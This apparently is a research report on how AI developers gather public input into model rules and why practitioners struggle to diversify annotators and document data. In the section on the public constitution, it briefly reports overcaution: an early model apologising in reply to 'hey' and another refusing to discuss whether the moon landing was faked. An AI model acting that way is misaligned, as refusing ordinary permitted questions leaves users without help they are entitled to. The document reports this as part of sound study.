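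Reading a principle doesn't show how a model will apply it. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had models apply the same principles to the same pairs of answers. Different models agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, while repeated judgments by one model agreed 81% of the time. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that models interpret vague rules differently unless told how to read them.

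Seeing other rules also affects how a model applies a given rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) had six judging models check 500 conversations against a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's model specification. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it saw all the rules together.

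For each conversation, Liao and colleagues checked whether the verdict on the whole set of rules matched the verdicts on the separate rules. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase arises because more checks produce more false alarms. If a model wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate checks, 57 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 44% of conversations. But when given the full set, the models were also consistently more lenient towards many individual rules, including some that OpenAI gives its highest priority.

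Anthropic's constitution gives outsiders a good account of what the company wants, which they can compare with Claude's behaviour. Anthropic warns of a gap between the two. The constitution is a weaker guide to the judgments that train Claude, because those also depend on the judging model, the exact prompts and any rubrics.

Cost and speed can explain the move to AI feedback even if developers had no wish to avoid ethical demands. Bai and colleagues admitted to choosing their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and said a larger group of stakeholders should develop them in future. Researchers already wrote the guidelines under RLHF, so their power to set the standards isn't new. But annotators had some freedom to interpret those guidelines, especially at Anthropic. AI feedback leaves that interpretation to a model, which removes much of the benefit of recruiting varied annotators.

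*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes restoring some of that influence by supplementing the principles with decisions on specific cases by people from varied cultural backgrounds. This would need far fewer annotators than a full set of comparisons, and their decisions could also be used to test the judging model. Developers could make that test public by releasing a sample of the model's comparisons with the principle behind each. Annotators' privacy would be less of an obstacle than with human judgments, although developers might still worry about helping competitors.

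## Public input into the rules a model follows

When a model judges answers by written principles, the people who write those principles have more influence than any single annotator. In 2023, Anthropic followed Bai and colleagues' suggestion that a larger group should write them, and asked roughly 1,000 Americans for input. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have also sought public input. Anthropic and OpenAI made small changes to their rules as a result, but every company kept the final decision.

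### How 1,000 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. According to their paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, they recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match it by race because they depended on the survey company's demographic tools.

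The sample was less representative than these targets suggest. In pilots, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements, so the researchers invited only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. This screening probably removed many people with little interest in AI. The researchers assumed it wouldn't distort the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but people can hear of ChatGPT without being interested enough to discuss AI.

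Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of which came from Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, but didn't discuss the statements because Polis doesn't allow replies.

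Turning the statements into a constitution took four steps:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible. This left 275, about a quarter of the total.
2. The researchers kept the statements with the broadest agreement.
3. They merged statements that made similar points.
4. They reworded the results as instructions for the judging model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

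In the first step, moderators limited what participants could ask for. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a new constitution would not give the model a way to report it. They were right about the technology, but their decision confined the exercise to how a chatbot answers, not what the company builds around it.

The second step used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. The measure multiplies the estimated shares who agree:

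group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group 1 × share agreeing in group 2

Three invented statements show how this differs from an ordinary vote.

| Statement | Group 1 (80% of people) | Group 2 (20% of people) | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99% | 60% | 91% | 0.59 |
| Second | 95% | 77% | 91% | 0.73 |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so the first statement would fail and the other two would pass, even though the third has the lowest overall agreement. This protects a minority that votes together much more than a majority label protects dissenting annotators, but it does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

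The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They wanted to stay close to a format that already worked in training, and they acknowledge that other limits were possible.

If both groups supported a statement equally, it needed about 85% agreement to be included. Few controversial statements can reach that level. Anthropic's post, also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, lists two that failed, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Participants also did not decide what the model should do when two accepted principles conflict. The exercise therefore mostly settled questions on which the public already agreed, and left the harder ones to Anthropic and its model.

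About half of the concepts in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Anthropic had borrowed from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while participants seem to have written most of their principles themselves, though one closely follows Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics.

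### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained two small models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's own constitution. Everything else was the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness. The early versions were so cautious that one answered "hey" with an apology for its previous inappropriate responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight.

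| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, relative score from annotators | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, relative score from annotators | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

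Public input had almost no effect on the models' abilities. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because the paper's table labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse its meaning. Either way, the gap is small, since 22 points on the chess-style rating scale correspond to winning about 53% of comparisons.

The questions in the bias test don't give enough information to answer them, so the test checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The principles on objectivity may also have helped, since an impartial model should be more likely to answer that it can't tell. However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could come from chance variation in training.

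In a test based on opinion surveys, the model with the public constitution gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, which survey respondents rarely do. The public had asked for a neutral chatbot, so the lower similarity doesn't by itself mean that the exercise failed.

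The same model was more willing to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer. Such examples suggest the public's principles had an effect, but the researchers had no direct test of whether the model followed them. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which they later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles were irrelevant to those prompts.

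### One principle in a released model

Participants in this research asked for answers that were "understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". In 2024, with Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle to encourage respect for disability rights and credited the research as its source. Public input therefore reached the fourth step on the scale of uptake, "used in a released model".

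The accessibility principle was easy to accept because Anthropic's constitution already discouraged discrimination but had no specific focus on accessibility, so adding it contradicted nothing. About half of the public's ideas had no close match in the constitution, and this is the only one of them that Anthropic is known to have adopted.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with the longer constitution. In its announcement, Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and expects to keep consulting specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The announcement doesn't mention a public process, and its summary of the main sections doesn't mention disability rights. The constitution's broader passages on ethics may cover disability rights, but nothing in the announcement indicates that Anthropic kept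 the public's principle as a separate rule.

Anthropic consulted far more people about AI in general for a study it published in March 2026. According to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. These customers described their hopes and fears, but they weren't a sample of the general public and didn't choose rules. The team responsible says on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* web page that it integrates findings from its research into changes to Claude's behaviour, but this general statement doesn't identify any rule that changed because of the interviews.

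### From OpenAI's grants to its Model Spec

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to develop democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and said the results would not bind the company. That June it also took part in an assembly with 1,000 Americans. According to a speech in the archive of PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, participants ranked competing values, such as honesty and harmlessness, and helped set the agenda for an online discussion. In early 2024 OpenAI announced a team to continue this work, which it calls collective alignment.

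OpenAI could incorporate the public's views into the Model Spec, its written statement of how its models should behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, OpenAI described the first version as a continuation of its collective alignment work and planned to use it as guidelines for the researchers and annotators who produce feedback data. A change to the Spec could therefore change which answers annotators prefer.

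For the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, early insights "directly informed some modifications", although the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more developed version. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. The process had six steps:

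1. OpenAI's researchers selected prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and models generated four answers to each.
2. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the ranking.
3. A model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Model Spec and ranked the same answers.
4. Where the two sets of rankings differed most, a researcher or a reasoning model proposed a change to the Spec.
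5. For the automated proposals, the ranking model applied the new wording to see whether it now agreed with participants more often. For the researcher's proposals, a model checked whether participants' explanations supported the change.
6. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with each proposal.

The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that participants would probably value a model recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one person cannot read a much larger group's explanations as carefully, so OpenAI expects to need automation if it consults more people.

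Participants and the ranking model agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The overall figure probably overstates public support for the Spec. OpenAI points out that the ranking model had already learned from human preferences, so it may have agreed with participants partly for that reason and not because of the Spec's wording.

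The automated check in the fifth step has a related weakness. It can show that new wording makes the ranking model agree more with participants, but it cannot show that participants wanted such a rule. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would recognise the proposals as their own.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and rejected

OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where participants wanted something already intended in the Spec, from changes of principle. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside, and it says two areas stand out among those it did not adopt. Two other companies summarize the details, OwnYourAI in *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase in *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

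| Outcome | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | Several | The model may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, including content about a particular politician or party |
| Deferred | One main area | Erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said needed more research and product work |
| Rejected | One main area | More tailored political content, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |

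The adopted example clarifies earlier text that already allowed general persuasive political content, provided it did not manipulate people by exploiting their characteristics. The new text keeps that condition and specifies that the permission depends on the audience, not on whom the content is about.

OpenAI published the study on 27 August 2025 and updated the Spec on 12 September. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits the process with "several other improvements", which it lists after larger changes on authority levels and on agents (models that take actions such as sending messages or buying things). This again reaches the fourth step on the scale if OpenAI trained later models on the revised text, as it says it generally does.

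Public input contributed to two versions of the Spec in 2025, which is more than Anthropic has reported for its constitution, but it is not yet standing practice. The release notes for the four later updates, from October 2025 to October 2026, do not credit any public process. Those updates include the largest revision, on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty, human agency and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement of that revision.

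OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it is still investing in collective alignment and has made many changes because of public feedback, including comments from ordinary feedback forms. According to the same document, anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a broad group of employees from different departments approves the final text.

### What OpenAI did with the rest of the data

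OpenAI also released the study's data, including criteria that participants wrote for judging the answers. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into rubrics for 986 prompts. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria, including ones that conflict. For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, some participants wanted the model to give arguments on both sides, while others wanted it to take a clear position.

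To score an answer, the researchers add up the criteria it meets. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

A criterion's weight is its average rating out of 10 multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 8, its weight is 8. If 16 people give another criterion an average of 8, its weight is 16, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Sixteen times as many people have only twice the influence, so an unusual idea still counts when few people rate it.

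The shorter version usually keeps four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. It is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer who used only the shorter version would lose most of the disagreement the study had collected, as happens when only the majority label from annotators is kept.

A follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new, tested the rubrics on 140 prompts. When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, for about 75% of pairs, because combining rankings averages out individual differences. The rubrics therefore predict the group's preferences moderately well but individual preferences poorly.

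The follow-up was a pilot that tested a way of measuring preferences, and it gave participants no new say over the Spec. Hitzig and colleagues present the rubrics as a tool for diagnosing models and studying disagreement, and stress that the rubrics represent participants' views, not OpenAI's.

### Meta's forums and Google DeepMind's STELA

Participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI studies gave their opinions individually. Meta's Community Forums use a method from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab in which people answer a survey, read background material, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The organisers can then see how informed discussion changes opinions.

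Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI involved 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations or behave like a human, as long as users knew. Meta held another forum in 2024 with people from five other countries, including India and Nigeria.

Meta's repetition of the forums is unusual, and participants had more chance to reconsider their views than in the other studies. Meta presented the results as guidance for its products, but there is no clear public record that any rule in a released model came from them. The forums are separate from Community Alignment, in which people chose between answers instead of discussing rules.

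In Google DeepMind's STELA, published in 2024, researchers held discussions about chatbot answers with four historically under-represented groups in the United States, whom AI developers are more likely to overlook, and drew up rules from what participants said. Two of the researchers, Gabriel and Isaac, had worked on the earlier papers about fair principles and participation so, as with datasheets, people who had written the recommendations helped a company try them.

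STELA shows that people in small groups can explain why an answer bothers them, which a vote on Polis cannot reveal. The study produced a set of rules, but Google has not publicly linked them to Gemini's training, so STELA, like Meta's forums, counts as a pilot.

### Whether the public gained any power

None of these exercises gave participants control over the outcome, but they differed in how much influence participants had over the questions.

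| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Who could refuse the result | Whether the developer repeated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set the topic, and participants wrote most of the statements | Anthropic | No similar process announced |
| OpenAI's grants | OpenAI suggested questions, and the teams designed their own processes | OpenAI | No, its own studies followed |
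| OpenAI's 2025 study | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Pilots came before it, and a test of the rubrics came after |
| Meta's forums | Meta and its partners | Meta | Yes, in other countries |
| STELA | Google DeepMind's researchers | Google | No repeat announced |

Critics of participation-washing would say that such exercises let a company look democratic without giving anything up. One test of this criticism is what happened when the public and the company wanted different things. The disability principle fitted what Anthropic already wanted, and OpenAI's new wording on political content clarified an existing permission. According to OwnYourAI, support for erotica also matched OpenAI's earlier intentions. The clearest conflict was over tailored political content, where OpenAI refused to adopt the public's preference.

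One refusal is not much evidence, but none of these companies has reported adopting a rule it had opposed. The criticism is therefore right that the companies hold the power to decide. It is less convincing as a claim that the exercises were only for show, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed a published rule and explained their methods in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them.

OpenAI also had a good reason to refuse. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and a political message written for one voter may look harmless. But a campaign that sent millions of them could tell each group something different and mislead people who had no part in the original conversation. OpenAI argues that its reviewers have to consider risks like this, which don't appear in the data, and whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends.

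The small size of the samples is a weaker reason, because a random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a population's opinion to within about 3 percentage points, however large the population. The bigger problem is who took part. OpenAI's participants all read English, and a third of them were in the United States. The other 18 countries averaged only about 37 participants each, too few to say much about what people in any one of those countries want.

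These reasons justify refusing some results, but they don't explain why the company should be the only judge of every refusal. A developer could name in advance some subjects on which it would accept the results, or let an outside body decide whether a safety objection is serious enough to override them. It could also show participants the final wording before adopting it, which would take little effort and address a limitation that OpenAI acknowledges.

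The public also has the least influence over the most important rules, because OpenAI says it is less likely to accept a proposal the higher the rule's authority in the Spec. Users can override many of the lower rules, for example by asking a chatbot to be blunt, but they cannot override the highest ones, which OpenAI says mainly prevent catastrophic risks, physical harm and illegal acts. Expert judgment should carry more weight than a public survey in deciding how to prevent a bomb attack. The argument for relying on experts is weaker for rules that also restrict what people can read or discuss, because deciding how much freedom to give up for safety isn't a purely technical matter.

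Some critics think that consulting the public about a chatbot's behaviour avoids the larger decision of whether to build it. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody voted for companies to build machines that could replace people. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just written that AI should "be governed by legitimate democratic processes". The two positions are compatible in principle, but an exercise like Anthropic's could not satisfy Lovely, because its participants chose rules for a chatbot the company had already decided to build.

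*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Independence would prevent a developer from choosing the questions or discarding inconvenient answers before anyone saw them. But the developer could still ignore the assembly's decisions unless it had committed beforehand to following them or a government enforced them.

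## What practitioners say helps or blocks change

Companies rarely explain why they never tried a recommendation, although OpenAI did explain why it refused to allow more tailored political content. Researchers have therefore interviewed and surveyed the people who build datasets, document them and organise public input. Most like the recommendations in principle. They blame slow progress mainly on their employers' priorities, unsuitable documentation forms and how little they can find out about the annotators.

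### Whom the researchers asked

Four studies examined particular recommendations. Heger, Marquis and colleagues had people at one company fill in a datasheet (*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 2022). Kapania, Taylor and Wang studied diversity among annotators (*A hunt for the Snark*, 2023). Groves, Peppin and colleagues asked about public participation in commercial AI labs (*Going public*, 2023). Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed people who had built datasets meant to be fair (*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, 2024).

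Two later studies covered data work more broadly. *Advancing Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Americans who work with language data, and *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) interviewed people who had managed or done annotation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, has the widest scope.

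| Study | Participants | Employers | Period | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heger and colleagues | 14, interviewed twice | One large technology company | Published 2022 | People valued documentation but had no consistent way of doing it |
| Kapania and colleagues | 16 interviews, 44 survey responses | AI industry | Published 2023 | People valued varied annotators but rarely planned for them |
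| Groves and colleagues | 12 interviews | Nine at AI companies, three outside experts | September 2022 to January 2023 | Participation was piecemeal, and participants had no power to decide |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30 interviews | Universities and companies | November 2023 to March 2024 | Obstacles arose at every stage of building a dataset |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 47 survey responses, focus group of 5 | Mixed, all in the US | Late 2023 to March 2024 | Commercial goals conflicted with fair representation |
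| Harvey and colleagues | 10 interviews | Research roles, some on industry projects | November to December 2025 | Annotation problems that look alike can have different causes |
| Deng and colleagues | 161 studies | Industry | Published 2019 to August 2025 | Awareness grew, but employers' support lagged behind |

The review covers "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. It counts how often researchers encountered each obstacle across the industry. Few of the 161 studies are about annotators, and most concern older kinds of AI that predict or classify, so applying the counts to feedback data takes some guesswork.

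### Time and money

The best-supported explanation is that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than developing AI systems. More than 120 of the 161 studies, about three quarters, mention this. Deng and colleagues report that the people doing responsible AI work often have to keep to a product team's timetable and budget, which leaves time only for superficial checks. Startups find this work even harder to support than large companies do.

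Recommendations to involve people also cost money to follow before they produce results. An employee of a large company told Groves and colleagues that for real participation, "you actually have to invest before you need something from people." A dataset builder in the study by Zhao and colleagues offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to annotate X-rays and other scans, and still had trouble finding them. Another dataset builder said that collecting data from underrepresented regions might require giving people smartphones first.

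Bad publicity doesn't seem to change these priorities much. Another interviewee at a large company told Groves and colleagues that five years of headlines about the technology industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". If managers share this view, an audit like Chalkidis's gives them little reason to start describing annotators again.

Publishing can also seem risky. One interviewee suggested that details of how a company ran a participation project might count as intellectual property. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding information from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so the concern probably isn't unique to that interviewee.

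### Nobody in charge

Groves and colleagues describe participation work in AI companies as "atomised", meaning it depends on scattered individuals and teams. Interviewees often said it was unclear who should lead it. One explained that burnout and lack of time kept employees from contacting colleagues who had already run such projects. A company can then repeat its mistakes without anyone noticing.

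Most interviewees also felt unable to fully describe what their own company was doing, although the researchers had mostly recruited people who knew the subject. Groves and colleagues conclude that companies probably made little use of participation. That was a reasonable inference in January 2023, but Anthropic and OpenAI began their public input exercises later that year.

Few studies directly support this explanation. Apart from these interviews, Deng and colleagues cite one study in which it was unclear who was responsible for documentation. They also find that more companies have created specialised responsible AI jobs since 2023, so the problem may be shrinking.

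Appointing someone helps only if that person knows what to do. More than 120 of the studies in the review found that people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the necessary training. In one of them, by Balayn and colleagues (2023), many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones were appropriate, then chose results to argue that a model was fair. Participatory work requires other skills, and several people told Groves and colleagues that AI staff often have no background in social science or community work.

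Responsibility for feedback data seems especially likely to be unclear. Researchers write the guidelines, someone else may negotiate the contract, and the vendor chooses the annotators. Each could reasonably assume that another is checking who the annotators are.

### Forms that do not fit the work

Heger and colleagues had 14 employees answer the complete list of datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with. The participants considered documentation useful for tasks such as finding datasets and getting to know unfamiliar ones. But they mostly cared whether the company had approved a dataset for a particular use, and paid less attention to whether anyone should use it or what could go wrong.

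The participants did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though some of the questions are about consent and pay. This is discouraging, because Gebru and colleagues hoped a datasheet would make people think. When participants didn't know an answer, they typically stopped there and didn't ask a colleague.

Some practitioners couldn't tell what counted as "the dataset" because their data arrived continuously. Preference comparisons that arrive in weekly batches raise the same problem.

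The exercise was harder than normal use would be because participants received every question at once in a Word document, without the usual guidance on when to answer each one. Heger and colleagues say the exercise should not count as an evaluation of datasheets. Two of the five researchers, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, had co-written the original proposal, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

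Participants wanted as much automation as possible, while Gebru and colleagues opposed it because a program can't reflect on a dataset. These positions could be reconciled by having software record the date of each batch, the number of annotators and the version of the guidelines, which would leave people more time for questions such as whose views are missing. Heger and colleagues similarly recommend automatic adaptation to each team's situation and more explicit prompts to reflect.

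More than 100 of the 161 studies support this explanation, finding that tools and guidelines were too general for the work people actually did. Deng and colleagues also cite two studies in which access to a form wasn't enough, as in the earlier tests of documentation tools, because models changed so quickly that teams struggled to keep their documentation current.

### Vendors between the team and the annotators

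Some practitioners couldn't follow the recommendations because they couldn't get the information they needed. One dataset builder told Zhao and colleagues that annotators' pay seemed fair across countries, but "we weren't able to get exact numbers, because that was confidential". Another wanted feedback from the annotators but couldn't collect it directly through the vendor's platform. Vendors may also withhold annotators' locations and demographic details.

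Kapania and colleagues found that practitioners rarely planned for a varied pool of annotators, partly because they could see little of how annotators were hired. Cunningham and colleagues list two other obstacles from the same study, fragmented operations and competing priorities. The practitioners understood the value of variety well, so another paper explaining it would probably not have changed much.

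*Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, 10 people who ran annotation companies, and 12 engineers, mostly working on machine learning or AI, who relied on annotated data. Most of the annotators labelled images or video for the car industry, which is very different work from comparing chatbot answers.

Deng and colleagues, drawing on *Whose AI Dream?* and the study by Kapania and colleagues, report that annotators often lacked training to recognise fairness problems, and that tight deadlines and intermediaries limited their contact with AI teams. Annotators' observations rarely influenced decisions. For instance, an annotator who notices that a guideline penalises a dialect may have no way to tell the person who wrote the guideline.

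Of the 161 studies it covers, the review cites five in which annotators had few ways to object to biased guidelines. It cites the same five as the research on how AI teams manage outside annotators, so the problem appeared in every study that looked closely at this relationship.

Practitioners tend to describe the vendor's secrecy as something that can't be changed. Their employer has more influence over it because, as the vendor's customer, it can ask for pay records or demographic summaries before signing the contract. An engineer who joins the project later doesn't have that bargaining power.

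### Personal questions and the law

Teams that deal with annotators directly may still hesitate to collect personal information. A dataset builder who wanted annotators from different backgrounds told Zhao and colleagues that some personal attributes "might even be illegal to ask about in a particular country". Deng and colleagues cite five studies in which companies had trouble recruiting users from specific groups, partly because of restrictions on demographic data. Those studies concern people who test products, so they are only indirect evidence about annotators.

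The dataset builder said only that legal limits "might" apply, and a team that never asks a lawyer may avoid questions it could lawfully ask. OpenAI could not legally hire annotators by demographic group, but it could invite the people it had hired to complete an optional, anonymous survey. Legal limits therefore explain unvaried recruitment better than they explain why later documents don't describe annotators.

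### Doubts about the benefit

Some practitioners doubt that these practices would improve their models enough to be worthwhile. One person told Groves and colleagues that they would like to do more participation work, but making language models truthful would be a higher priority. Another recalled a project in which members of the public discussed the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company didn't think it had any useful impact.

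That interviewee suggested discussing a specific technology instead. Employees on product teams similarly said that clear goals produced clearer feedback. OpenAI's 2025 study fits this advice, because ranking answers to particular prompts gave its staff results they could compare with a rule.

Zhao and colleagues report that one dataset builder was "a bit skeptical" that developers would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some builders had therefore focused on smaller datasets for testing models. This could help explain why DICES became a benchmark but has no known role in training a released model.

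Using agreement between annotators to measure quality can also make good practice look bad. A dataset builder said that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions", but reviewers of academic papers may still expect high agreement and treat anything else as a sign of poor data. Harvey and colleagues argue that agreement is a weak test of quality, because annotators can all misunderstand an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and that it isn't necessarily meaningful for preferences. A developer that rewards its vendor for high agreement could be encouraging the uniformity that Prabhakaran and colleagues warned about.

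Only a few accounts in two studies directly support the explanation that practitioners doubt the benefit, because Deng and colleagues report a count for low priority but not for these doubts. The doubts are partly reasonable. Researchers have shown in experiments that individual judgments and more varied answers can improve training, but nobody has published a comparable result for a leading commercial model.

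### What managers' support can do

Managers can remove several of these obstacles by providing money, assigning responsibility and insisting on better contracts, but they can also stop the work. Deng and colleagues cite six studies in which leaders resisted responsible AI work that would cost money or delay a launch.

Funding doesn't guarantee independence. One employee of a large company told Groves and colleagues that their participation work had satisfactory support, but recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person described colleagues treating a conversation with some Black participants as proof that a product was fair. This is one person's account, but it is fairly direct evidence of participation-washing from inside a company.

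Support seems to work better when it rewards employees for doing the work. In two studies in the review, good documentation had become part of some employees' performance targets, and they kept producing it even though it was laborious. Earlier studies had mostly found people documenting data on their own initiative, with little reward.

### What practitioners say worked

Before 2023, practitioners in the reviewed studies often described testing for bias only after a public complaint or because a colleague happened to mention a problem. In later studies, more practitioners had established procedures. One study found that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn to use the tools.

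Most of this evidence compares different people in different years. Vaast used a better method, interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. These practitioners perceived a shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but their perceptions could be more positive than their companies' behaviour.

Deng and colleagues also report what helped teams get support or change their routines.

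| What helped | Example | Studies cited |
|---|---|---|
| Laws, including expected ones | Teams used the risk of breaking a law to justify spending | 6 |
| Performance targets | Employees kept up laborious documentation | 2 |
| Demand from customers | Work on explaining models gained support once customers wanted it | 2 |
| Adapting a checklist | Data scientists and product managers customised the items and built them into existing tools | 1 |
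| Tools for a specific use or stage | Researchers designed a tool for spotting possible harms with ten practitioners | 19 |

The last figure counts studies that proposed a tailored tool, often one developed with practitioners, but it doesn't show whether anyone kept using these tools.

The result on customer demand fits the Transparency Index, where three companies that sell mainly to businesses had the highest scores. The result on laws is encouraging too, but a law can only motivate companies to do what it covers, and current laws require little information about annotators. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted some regulation to encourage participation, though one expected companies to look for ways around it.

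Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners had begun writing internal guidelines on fair pay and better conditions for annotators. Several teams had also experimented with new pay structures, mental health resources and better communication between engineers and annotators. Ethics researchers wanted these changes, and DeepMind's living wage rule shows that at least one developer made a similar change company-wide.

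The review gives weak evidence for its claim that these improvements are recent. It cites two papers from 2021 and 2022 for the changes to pay and communication, but it also cites them for the earlier, more negative picture. It cites *Whose AI Dream?* and a paper from 2020 for the guidelines. Good and bad practice probably existed at the same time at different companies, and these sources can't establish that annotators' conditions improved over time.

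### Who is missing from the interviews

These studies mostly include people willing to discuss the subject. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and posted two group messages to get 12 interviews, and three interviewees didn't allow the researchers to quote them. People who care about participation are more likely to agree to an interview, so the interviews probably overstate how much support participation has inside companies.

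The samples are narrow in other ways. About 60% of respondents to the survey by Cunningham and colleagues described their expertise as beginner or intermediate. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia, where many annotators live. The review is also partly an insiders' account, since five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research and all nine have published studies of this kind.

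Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where speed and high stakes may create different problems. A company that can afford millions of preference comparisons can probably afford to survey its annotators, so lack of time and money may be a weaker explanation at these companies than at a startup.

People may also misjudge or misreport their reasons. Blaming a vendor or a law is more comfortable than admitting that nobody cared enough to ask, and an engineer may not know why a manager refused a request. Few researchers have checked such explanations against behaviour. Of the 161 studies, three observed practitioners at work and two ran controlled experiments. Researchers have also studied engineers, designers and responsible AI specialists more than the lawyers, executives and purchasing staff who could confirm whether the law forbade a question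 or a vendor refused to answer it.
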